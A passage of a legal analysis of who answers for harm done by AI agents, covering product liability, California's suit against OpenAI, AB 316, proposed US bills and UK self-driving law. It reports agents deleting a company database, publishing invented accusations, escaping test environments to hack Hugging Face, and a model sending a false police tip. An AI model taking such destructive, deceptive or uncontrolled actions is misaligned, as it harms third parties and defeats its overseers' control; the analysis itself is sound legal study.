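The check would almost certainly have prevented the loss, since Heyneman said he couldn't pay. The developer would answer that people buy an overnight agent so that it can make arrangements overnight. That is reasonable for a £20 booking fee, so the product might require approval only above a spending cap. If it had such a cap and Heyneman had turned it off, he would bear more of the blame. But Yao wouldn't treat that choice as permission for everything. Someone who lets an agent send replies by itself hasn't agreed to let it invent accusations and send them.

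In the PocketOS case, the cloud provider, Railway, already let customers undo deletions made from its dashboard, which is very strong evidence that a safer design was practical. Railway extended the undo period to its programming interface after the incident, but US federal courts generally don't admit later repairs as proof of a defect, because companies might otherwise put off making them. That rule wouldn't exclude the dashboard's undo period, which existed before the incident.

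### The dropped phone

*Benavides v. Tesla* (2025) shows how a jury may divide the blame between the person who switched on an automated system and the company that made it. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a T-junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV with two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

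Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. He had taken his eyes off the road, and his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of the speed. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, had done too little to keep them attentive and had overstated what the system could do. The judge dismissed a manufacturing-defect claim before the trial, which left the claims about design and warnings for the jury.

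In August 2025 the jury held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which are meant to punish a defendant and not to compensate anyone. Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share of the compensation, so Tesla owed:

0.33 × $129 million + $200 million ≈ $243 million

McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately. Tesla said after the verdict that it would appeal. It also asked the court to throw out the verdict or grant a new trial, but Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026.

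Under the strong form of the initiator rule, McGee would have owed all the damages, because he engaged the system, could have braked, and admitted in court that he had trusted it too much. The jury assigned him 67% of the blame but evidently thought that Tesla had made this sort of carelessness more likely. Someone whose agent works overnight has much less chance to intervene than a driver does, which is a reason to expect that person's share to be smaller. But the 67% figure did not come from a formula, and another jury could have chosen a different one.

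### Is an AI agent a product in the United States?

Nobody doubted that a Tesla is a product, but it is less certain that software is one, because American product liability law developed around physical goods. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide, and a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book aren't a product. The judges remarked in passing that software might be different if it fails to do what it was designed to do.

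The leading ruling on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024 following months of conversation with chatbots on the Character.AI app. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, let her product claims proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app, such as its lack of age checks, and not the ideas or expression in the conversations. Conway also let a claim proceed that Google was liable as a component maker.

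One trial judge made this ruling when deciding whether the lawsuit could continue, and assumed for that purpose that the allegations were true. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury had heard the case or an appeals court had reviewed the ruling.

Conway's distinction should help people harmed by an agent's actions, because deleting a database doesn't express an idea. It helps Shambaugh less, since the harm to him came entirely from words. He could argue that the defect was the agent's ability to publish without approval, but the maker would answer that his complaint was about what the post said.

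Lawsuits over social media suggest that judges will disagree about when harm counts as a product defect. In 2023 a federal judge in California examined the platforms feature by feature and let some product claims go ahead. A state judge in Los Angeles rejected strict product liability in similar cases but allowed negligence claims, and in March 2026 a jury there found Meta and YouTube negligent. Lawyers often plead both strict liability and negligence. A suit that Florida filed in June included both, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

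### What the European directive changes

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud, and treats AI developers as manufacturers. It does not treat information alone as a product. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers earlier ones. An agent that went on sale before the December date would therefore probably stay under the old rules until an update changed it substantially, which would make it count as newly released.

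A product is defective under the new directive if it lacks the safety that the public is "entitled to expect" or that the law requires. This resembles the American consumer expectations test, but bad publicity doesn't necessarily reduce the safety people are entitled to expect. The standard covers safety, not usefulness, so an agent isn't defective just because it fails to find Heyneman a speaking slot. A company can't make a defective product safe by listing everything that might go wrong. The warnings in Anthropic's consumer terms would do little against a claim that the product is defective, and the cap on its liability would have no effect, because no contract can limit what the maker owes an injured person under the directive.

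The directive also requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. Its introductory recitals, which guide interpretation, add that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" and that behaviour causes harm. Developers therefore can't excuse themselves by saying that a learning machine is unpredictable. An agent that rewrites its own instruction files would probably come under this rule, even though its model stays the same.

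Makers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. They lose that defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within their control, and they count as having control if they can supply updates. OpenAI and Anthropic run their main models on servers they control and can change the models at any time, so they would rarely be able to use this defence.

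For many victims, the rules on evidence may matter most. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, including documents it has to compile for the purpose. If the maker doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement, such as a legal duty to keep logs, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use, and a claimant might argue that an agent that erases a disk while fixing a password has malfunctioned just as obviously. If a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The maker can rebut each of these presumptions.

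For example, a family whose photographs an agent deleted would not have to explain how the model works. Yao similarly suggests that American courts could treat missing or selective logs as evidence of a bad design and draw conclusions against whoever controlled the logging.

The directive makes manufacturers and others in the supply chain liable, but not a business that merely uses an agent carelessly when the agent isn't defective. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to ease the burden of proof in claims based on fault, which could have included claims against deployers. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and formally withdrew it that October. Someone who sues a deployer for carelessness therefore still depends on national law and its ordinary rules of proof.

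The European Union also treats a careless initiator differently than Florida does. Under the directive, a third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce what the maker owes the victim. If the Key Largo crash had come under these rules, Tesla would have owed all the compensation a court awarded, and could then have tried to recover part of it from McGee under national law. The initiator's carelessness reduces the victim's claim only if the initiator is the victim or someone the victim is responsible for.

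### Which losses count

Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage. It covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data, except data used for professional purposes. Compensation includes the financial losses that follow from such damage. Purely economic loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination are not grounds for a claim by themselves.

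Heyneman paid nearly 4,000 euros, but nobody was injured and nothing broke, so his loss was purely economic. He could not recover it under the directive even if he proved that the missing approval step was a defect. He would have similar trouble in the United States, where courts usually leave purely financial losses from a defective product to contract law. The Supreme Court took that view in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a case about ship turbines that had damaged only themselves. Heyneman's contract would be one written by the company that sold him the agent.

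PocketOS could not use the directive either, because it is a company and the data was professional. If an agent wiped a self-employed photographer's laptop, the directive would cover the holiday pictures but not the client work or any file used for both. If the photographer could restore the holiday pictures from a free backup, there might be no loss to claim. The people who came to collect their rental cars on Saturday morning could claim as individuals, but they mostly lost time, and the bookings were the rental firms' business records. American courts have not settled whether deleted data counts as damaged property.

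Harm to Shambaugh's reputation isn't on the list. A medically recognised illness would count, but he would still have to show that a product caused it and not just the information in a blog post. His natural claim is for defamation, but the operator he would bring it against remains anonymous.

The directive also would not cover the leak of the bakery's lowest price or the emails to people who had asked the recruitment agency not to contact them. The stranger who came home to find that an agent had sent a locksmith to the wrong flat might have a claim if the flat were in Dublin, where the directive applies, instead of London. A changed lock is arguably damage to property, and the hotel bill resulted from it. The stranger would still have to show that one misread address made the agent defective.

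So product liability suits an agent that drives a car or controls a boiler much better than one that works in an office. Office agents mostly cause harm by promising money, losing business records, leaking secrets or insulting people. Victims may still have claims in contract, negligence or defamation, which the directive does not affect, but they don't get the advantages of suing under it.

### What the makers can say in reply

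Makers often argue that the customer misused the product. In the United States, misuse that the maker should have foreseen usually reduces the damages instead of defeating the claim, as it did in *Benavides*. Similarly, the European Union's directive includes in foreseeable use any misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a lapse of concentration by a machine operator. A person who approves an agent's fortieth request of the morning without reading it has made much the same mistake, and companies that make users approve every request should expect it.

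The maker may also argue that the deployer changed the product. Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control and then puts it on the market or into commercial service takes on a manufacturer's liability. If no safety rule sets the threshold, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates or increases a danger. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes a similar provision in the AI LEAD Act, a bill two US senators introduced in September 2025.

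Connecting an agent to a mailbox or writing its instructions will rarely meet that definition, because developers sell agents for customers to configure. Retraining a general model to give medical advice might meet it. OpenClaw's default SOUL.md file contains text inviting the agent to change the file, so a company that sold a product containing it could hardly claim that it didn't foresee the changes.

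OpenClaw is free, and the directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Supply counts as commercial if the supplier charges a price or collects personal data for anything beyond improving the software's security or compatibility. If a company builds exempt software into a product it sells, the company is liable for the software's defects, rather than the volunteers who wrote it.

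It is less clear how this applies to open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model for anyone to download. A company that gives a model away to attract customers to its paid services may well be acting commercially, and a licence that restricts what people do with the model may not count as open source. Once somebody has downloaded the weights, the developer may be unable to update that copy, so it can more easily argue that the model has left its control. This gives a company that can't recall a dangerous model a better defence than one that can, which seems backwards.

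The supplier of a component has a defence if the fault lay in the design of the product that contains it. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data ran on Anthropic's model inside Cursor's coding tool. If the loss were of a kind the law covers, Anthropic could argue that Cursor decided when the agent had to ask for approval, and Cursor could reply that its rules were clear enough and the model broke them. If both products were defective, the victim could collect the full amount from either company.

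Finally, a maker can avoid liability by proving that the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect, although EU countries may restrict this defence. So many incidents have now been published that the defence is no longer plausible for an agent that uses a stray password, though it would have been for the first one that did. California bars the argument that the AI acted autonomously.

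### *California v. OpenAI*

The most prominent US lawsuit over autonomous agents doesn't use product liability. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a whole community shares. The state does accuse OpenAI of the "known testing of a dangerous product without oversight", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). But nobody had bought the experimental models in the test, and the state is suing on behalf of the public, not an injured customer.

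Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He doesn't need to show that OpenAI could have predicted an attack on Hugging Face in particular. He alleges that OpenAI knew its models could take destructive and deceptive steps to finish a task, removed safeguards for testing, and ran the models in an environment with exploitable flaws and too little supervision. He also alleges that the company missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. This argument is stronger than the general one that AI sometimes goes wrong, because it describes the danger specifically enough to suggest precautions, such as better isolation and monitoring.

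Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. He says the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices. It also seeks restitution, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each by the two named defendants, the penalties would total at most $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court instead counted each customer the company misled as a violation. Either way, the orders to change its practices probably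 matter more than the penalties. None of these remedies would directly compensate Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own claim.

By early December the case had not moved past the complaint, and the allegations were unproven. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit seems to single the company out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". That may be a fair objection to California's choice of whom to sue, but it does little to help OpenAI argue that the harm was unforeseeable. If every major lab had identified the problem before July, OpenAI had more reason to expect it.

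## What do lawmakers and regulators now require?

California's lawsuit against OpenAI depends on laws that are much older than AI agents. Lawmakers have begun to write rules specifically for agents, but few are in force, and some of the most quoted positions are only statements by officials. The table compares the main rules and statements as they stood in early December 2026. The last column matters because a rule that requires intent applies to far fewer people than one that requires only carelessness.

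| Measure | Status | Who answers | For what | State of mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 316, California | Law, in force since January 2026 | Whoever is liable under existing law | Harm involving AI | Whatever the claim already requires |
| AI LEAD Act, US Senate | Bill, introduced in September 2025 | Developers, and deployers in some cases | Harm from a defective AI product | Carelessness for design claims, none for strict liability claims |
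| AI AGENT Act, US Senate | Bill, introduced in July 2026 | Companies that provide agents to users | Disloyalty to the user and misuse of data | None stated in the sponsor's summary |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, US Senate | Bill, announced in October 2026 | Operators and developers, under separate duties | Hacking by an agent | Knowledge and recklessness for operators, knowledge or reason to know for developers |
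| CLAIM Act, US House | Draft, October 2026 | Developers | Harm their agents cause | None |
| Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Statement, September 2026 | The humans who operate the agent | Harm to consumers | Consumer law doesn't require intent |
| White House Super Intelligence Force | Statement, October 2026 | AI companies | Reporting incidents and repairing harm | None stated |
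| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Voluntary guidance, January 2026 | The deploying organisation and the people who oversee the agent | The agent's actions | None, since existing law decides liability |

None of the four proposals in Congress appears to have become law, so California's measure is the only one in the table that binds an American court.

### The excuse that California removed

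California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) applies to lawsuits over harm that AI allegedly caused. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm".

Suppose a California car rental firm had sued PocketOS over the bookings it lost when a coding agent deleted the database. PocketOS could not defend itself by saying that the agent chose to delete the data. It could still argue that its own conduct didn't cause the loss, that no reasonable person would have foreseen it, or that Cursor or Railway was more at fault. The statute expressly preserves evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". An AI agent is presumably neither, so a jury could not assign 60% of the blame to the software and limit the rental firm to 40% of its loss.

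The statute's phrase "developed, modified, or used" covers the initiator, the deployer and the developer, but the statute doesn't specify which of them is responsible. All three lose the same excuse, and none acquires a new duty. In its analysis of the bill, *AB 316* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the question in any such lawsuit is "which humans (or corporations owned by humans) should be held responsible". The claimant still has to prove negligence, a defect or whatever else the claim requires, and a victim who can't prove a case against anybody receives nothing. AB 316 therefore falls short even of the weak form of the initiator rule, under which some human or organisation always answers.

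TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, warned that the bill risked creating strict liability because defendants might lose their arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error. Legislators added the list of preserved defences in September 2025, which answers most of that concern. Chamber of Progress, another trade group, made the better objection that the bill ruled out defences before anyone had worked out when victims can sue.

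The excuse that was removed may also never have helped defendants much. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) found no defendant who had used it successfully. Its main illustration was *Moffatt*, a case the airline lost.

Courts will have to decide how far the ban goes, because a good lawyer can turn much of the forbidden argument into a permitted one. For example, a defendant who can't argue that the agent acted on its own can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do. The Assembly committee also wondered whether owners of rogue AI would argue that it had acted outside the scope of its duties, like an employee who goes off on personal business. The statute doesn't mention this argument, which sounds like the forbidden one but is strictly a reason why an employer's liability might not apply in the first place.

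### The intent gap in hacking law

AB 316 concerns civil lawsuits, so it doesn't help a prosecutor. The main American hacking statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which makes it a crime to access a computer intentionally without authorisation. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) quotes the Justice Department's instructions that its lawyers must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised.

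That is very hard to prove about the attack on Hugging Face. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing in September that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports, they would read like an indictment with a confession attached. But no employee broke in or told the agents to, and a prosecutor can't charge the agents.

The statute does cover some people who did more damage than they meant to. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread through the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. He hadn't wanted to disable them, but he was guilty because he had meant the program to enter computers he had no right to use. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended even an unauthorized entry.

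A recent ruling helps identify who is responsible for an agent's actions, but it doesn't settle the question. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose browsing agent shops on Amazon for customers, and won the preliminary injunction that Baker McKenzie described as on hold. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the injunction. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), the court reasoned that under the hacking statute the person accesses the computer, not the agent. That person is fairly easy to identify when a customer tells an agent to buy toilet paper, but when an agent carries out an attack that nobody requested, the same reasoning attributes the access to someone who didn't intend the attack.

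Lawyers disagree about whether repeated hacking by AI agents would satisfy the law's knowledge requirement. Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and cybersecurity lawyer, told Johnson that only the first company whose agents hacked somebody could say it hadn't known they might. Leonard Bailey, who used to run the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said he would not look to the current statute. Bailey seems right about the present law. A company that knows its agents sometimes break into computer systems may be reckless to keep running them, but it doesn't necessarily know that one of them is breaking into a particular server at a given moment.

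Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). His claim is easiest to accept for criminal liability, because of the intent requirement. Civil liability is broader, since a careless company can be liable for harm it never intended. But if the developer and the user both took reasonable care and the product had no legally recognised defect, a victim's claims against both could fail. This would be a responsibility gap in law, and AB 316 would not fill it, because removing a defence doesn't give anyone a claim. On 2 December, Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, still saw essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

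### Separate duties for operators and developers

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to close the gap by amending the hacking statute. According to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026), their AI Agent Accountability Act would make operators liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. It would also make developers liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew, or had reason to know, what their systems could do.

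A Taiwanese report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), adds that both duties carry criminal and civil liability, and that the US attorney general and state attorneys general could prosecute. Hawley's office announced the bill on 1 October in a release carried by Targeted News Service. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that the senators had already introduced it.

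Neither duty depends on whether any human wanted the break-in. Suppose, as before, that a letting agency's AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers while looking for a locksmith. Under the present statute, the manager who asked for a locksmith has committed no crime. Under the bill, the manager would probably still escape liability the first time, but not after seeing the agent do the same thing the week before and letting it carry on. That is a sensible limit, and it makes liability much narrower than a rule that makes the initiator answer for every outcome.

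The phrase "an agent that recklessly causes" damage is awkward, however, because recklessness normally means ignoring a known risk. If "recklessly" describes the agent, a court has to find something like a state of mind in software, which the bill is supposed to avoid. The word makes more sense if it describes the operator. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) supports that reading, describing Hawley's plan as liability for reckless design by companies and reckless deployment by users.

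The meaning of "operator" also matters. If the term covers anyone who starts an agent, an office worker could be prosecuted over a system whose passwords and limits the employer chose. If it means the organisation that deploys the agent, the worker faces little risk. In a criminal law, Congress should define the term in the text rather than leave it to the first trial.

The duty on developers is stricter than it looks because the leading companies test their models for hacking ability, so nearly all of them know what their systems can do. The dispute would be about whether their safeguards were reasonable, which is an ordinary negligence question. Negligence is a normal basis for a civil claim, but Murphy has said that executives could go to prison, and criminal law seldom imprisons people for mere carelessness. If one team ignored an alert and another never heard about it, as happened at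 OpenAI, a prosecutor would also have to identify which executive was careless.

### Bills that start with the developer

Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, released a draft of the CLAIM Act in early October. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

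Under a rule like Trahan's, the developer would pay people whom negligence law leaves with nothing, such as the stranger locked out by a letting agency's agent when nobody had been careless. The developer could recover the cost through its prices. Ohm also urged senators to adopt strict liability for developers. But making the developer always pay would give the letting agency less reason to check an address, even though the agency often knows more than the developer about whether the address is right.

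The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with the Democrat Dick Durbin, is older and more conventional. It would "classify AI systems as products", according to Hawley's office, and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design, failure to warn and broken promises about a product. It would also allow strict liability claims, according to the National Law Review. But for a design claim, the bill text on congress.wiki requires the claimant to prove that the developer failed to use reasonable care. Someone who can prove that may already have a negligence claim under state law.

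The bill is more original in how it treats users, almost reversing the initiator rule. In their section-by-section summary of the AI LEAD Act, Durbin and Hawley define a deployer as anyone who "uses or operates" the product for personal or commercial use, which includes most initiators. A deployer takes on a developer's liability only by substantially modifying or intentionally misusing the system. Otherwise, if the developer is in court and able to pay, the judge must dismiss the deployer from the case.

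The one large exception is that if the developer is insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts, the deployer can be held liable as though it had designed the product, and can then try to recover the money. A small business that builds its agent on a bankrupt start-up's model could therefore be liable for design choices it never saw. That would be hard on the business, but it would give the victim someone to sue and give customers a reason to ask whether a cheap supplier could pay for an accident. State law would also mostly remain in force, so a victim could presumably still bring an ordinary negligence claim against a careless user.

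The AI LEAD Act would also make contract terms unenforceable if they waive a user's rights or unreasonably limit liability for harm from an AI system. The liability cap in Anthropic's consumer terms would clearly be open to challenge.

### A duty of loyalty to the user

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act has a similar name to the Hawley–Murphy bill but is largely about competition. Warner introduced it on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI reported its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The bill would require large online platforms to give approved agents secure access, which would settle disputes like Amazon's with Perplexity through legislation.

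In return, agents would have to act with "a duty of loyalty to their user", according to Senator Mark Warner's office in *AI AGENT Act*, its summary of the June draft. They would have to protect the user's data, act openly in the user's best interest and show websites that they have valid authorisation. The FTC would keep a registry of trusted agents and could quickly remove products that abuse users' trust. CyberScoop reported that providers would also have to link each agent to its human operator's identity and let users grant or withdraw permission.

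Since software can't owe a duty, the company that provides the agent would have to answer for a breach. Heyneman might have benefited, because an agent that commits its user to an expensive sponsorship without asking is arguably not acting in the user's best interest, and the businessman in Davos could have checked whether the agent had authority to spend money. The identity rules might have helped Scott Shambaugh learn who was running the agent that attacked him, if they had applied to an operator who had assembled it from free software.

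But loyalty to the user does little to protect everyone else. The agent that wrote about Shambaugh was, if anything, too focused on getting its code accepted. Lior worried about excessive loyalty in AI systems, and a law that strengthens the duty to the user needs another rule to protect strangers.

### The case for relying on existing law

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has made a similar case for existing liability law. Ohm partly agrees, though he also wants strict liability. He told senators that the common law has adapted to new technology for centuries and that state tort law could hold AI companies to account.

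The argument has some force, because a judge can look at what one company knew and did before one accident, while Congress would have to define agents, operators and safeguards for products that change every few months. Bailey also doubted that amending the hacking statute would help, since such laws are supposed to apply to any technology.

But courts are slow, and until they rule, nobody knows who has to take precautions. The Children's Advocacy Institute, which co-sponsored AB 316, complained that courts took 25 years to decide that Amazon's marketplace was subject to the same product liability law as a corner shop. That is an advocate's figure, but most of the agents now on sale will be obsolete in 25 years. Existing law also has gaps; for example, it provides no way to prosecute a hack that no human intended.

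FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson takes a position that sounds close to the initiator rule. In September he warned AI companies that human operators, not the tools, are accountable for "rogue" AI (Bolt, 2026, *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI*). Brinsa expects this refusal to treat agents as independent actors to put responsibility on the people who wrote an agent's instructions, gave it authority and controlled the evidence. Those may be three different people, and possibly none of them started the run.

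The FTC has an advantage over prosecutors because it can enforce the FTC Act's ban on unfair and deceptive business practices without proving that a company intended the harm. Zweifel-Keegan therefore concludes, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, that consumer protection law covers what autonomous agents do, while criminal hacking law may not. But the FTC usually can't fine a company for its first unfair practice. It normally obtains an order first and can seek fines if the company violates it.

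Two years earlier, Ferguson had dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. He objected to punishing a developer for making a general-purpose tool that customers might misuse. The two positions are consistent if responsibility falls on whoever was using the tool. A sales manager who has an agent forge reviews would be responsible for those reviews, and OpenAI would be responsible for agents it launched itself. The positions are harder to reconcile when a customer runs a general-purpose agent for an innocent purpose and it does something neither the customer nor the developer wanted. In that case, Ferguson's "operators" would mean the customer and Bessent's "creators" would mean the developer.

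In October the FTC was planning to seek information and testimony from executives at leading AI developers, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*. On 29 September the White House had persuaded AI executives to sign safety commitments, including controls and audits. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but no court will enforce them.

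On 9 October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents involving their models and repair any harm, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The Force said it would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", Stanciuc reported.

This demand for organisational accountability is useful because a company can report an incident and clean up after it before anyone has decided who was to blame. But a White House statement is weaker than a statute with a deadline and a penalty, and it doesn't give the police department or anyone else a right to compensation.

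### Guidance outside the United States

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released some of the most detailed official guidance on agents, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and creates no new liability, but it treats the organisations that deploy agents and the humans who oversee them as accountable for what the agents do.

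It then divides the work among several parties. Leaders, product teams, security staff and users within the organisation should each have defined responsibilities, and contracts should set out what the model developer and other suppliers must do. Humans should approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, and the organisation should check that they haven't started approving everything out of habit. Before users take on their responsibilities, the organisation has to tell them what the agent can do and train them where necessary.

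Singapore's framework gives the deployer the central role, and the initiator is one of several other people with a role. Under it, the accounting firm whose agent leaked the bakery's lowest price would have had to decide beforehand who would limit which folders the agent could access and who would approve its emails. Ben, who typed the vague request, would have needed to know that the agent could send a whole file. None of this would give the bakery's owner a new legal claim, but a court might well treat a firm's failure to take such basic steps as evidence of carelessness.

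Britain's Competition and Markets Authority advised in 2026 that a business that uses an AI agent to deal with customers is as responsible for it under consumer law as it would be for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. This resembles the employer analogy but avoids the question of whether software can commit a wrong, because consumer law regulates how the business treats its customers.

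Besides its product liability directive, the European Union has the AI Act, which sets binding rules for high-risk systems, including software that screens job applicants. From December 2027, a deployer of such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer that put one untrained night-shift worker in charge of thirty AI recruitment agents would probably break that rule, regardless of who started the agents.

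## How could responsibility be divided among the people and companies involved?

An AI agent can cause a loss even when an employer has put a well-trained person in charge of it, as the EU's AI Act will require for high-risk systems. Lawyers and academics have proposed several ways to divide such losses, and Great Britain has enacted one for self-driving cars.

### The person in the driving seat

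British law has long applied something like the initiator rule to cars. Drivers answer for how the car moves, even when they have switched on cruise control or lane-keeping. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* keeps that rule for driver assistance but makes an exception for cars the government has authorised as self-driving, which must be able to travel safely and legally while nobody watches the road.

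Every authorised car must have a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, with general responsibility for keeping it up to the standard. The company must have a good reputation and sound finances, and its name is listed on a public register. If a car breaks a traffic rule, the government can suspend the authorisation, which may cover every car of that type. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) also list civil penalties and orders to correct the problem.

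Suppose Amira turns on an authorised self-driving feature on the motorway and her car speeds through roadworks. She is the "user-in-charge", someone who could take control of the car but isn't controlling it. The UK Parliament gave people in her position immunity from offences that arise from the way the car drives. The regulator deals with the company, even though Amira started the car and chose the destination.

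Amira keeps the duties she can carry out before leaving or from her seat. She has to insure the car, keep it roadworthy, secure its load, make sure children wear seatbelts, pay tolls and park legally. She must also stay awake and off her phone, because the car may alert her that she must take over. It has to give her enough time and keep driving safely while she gets ready. If she ignores the alert, her immunity ends when the time runs out, but she still isn't responsible if the car fails to handle her lack of response safely. She also loses her immunity if she tampers with the car to make the feature work where the government hasn't authorised it.

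An agent that works while its owner sleeps is more like a car with nobody in the driving seat. The Act requires such journeys to have a licensed operator, a company with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. Anyone who sends out a driverless car without a licensed operator commits an offence, unless they couldn't reasonably have known it lacked one.

The Act also makes it an offence to market driver assistance in a way that could lead people to think they needn't watch the road. Under a similar rule for AI agents, a company couldn't advertise an agent that works while you are away and then use its terms of service to require you to watch it.

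Compensation is separate from these offences and regulations, and comes under UK Parliament's *Automated vehicles*, the first part of a 2018 statute. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays whoever suffered injury or property damage, including the insured person. The victim doesn't have to show who was careless. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK’s Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, and can pay less if the victim was partly to blame.

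Nobody yet knows how well the 2024 Act works, because the government can't authorise a car until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, told Parliament in June that the statement would come before it in 2027. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* puts full implementation in the second half of that year.

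The scheme would also be hard to copy for office agents. A regulator can compare a self-driving car with a careful and competent human driver, but there is no similar test for an agent that might both book a flight and rewrite a database. A self-driving car also has a manufacturer that can register, whereas no single company built the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, and none would have volunteered to take responsibility for it. Its operator would therefore have stayed responsible by the Act's logic, like the driver of an ordinary car.

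### The initiator rule as a default

The British approach leaves the person responsible until a company has formally taken over. Some writers on AI agents prefer to leave responsibility with the person who uses the agent. SecureWorld's *AI Agent Accountability Has Gone to the Dogs* (2026) compares OpenAI's agents to a dog and argues, "It's not the dog's fault, it's yours."

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, gives a more careful argument, starting from the premise that nobody can make a promise on behalf of anyone else. A supplier can only offer a service, and whoever receives the offer decides whether to rely on it, so responsibility moves towards the user. The model returns text, the agent software acts on it when it could have rejected it, and the end user chose to use the whole chain. Burgess therefore gives the agent's owner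 "ultimate responsibility" and the end user the final responsibility for having used the service. Users confirm this arrangement by agreeing to terms and conditions under which they bear the risk.

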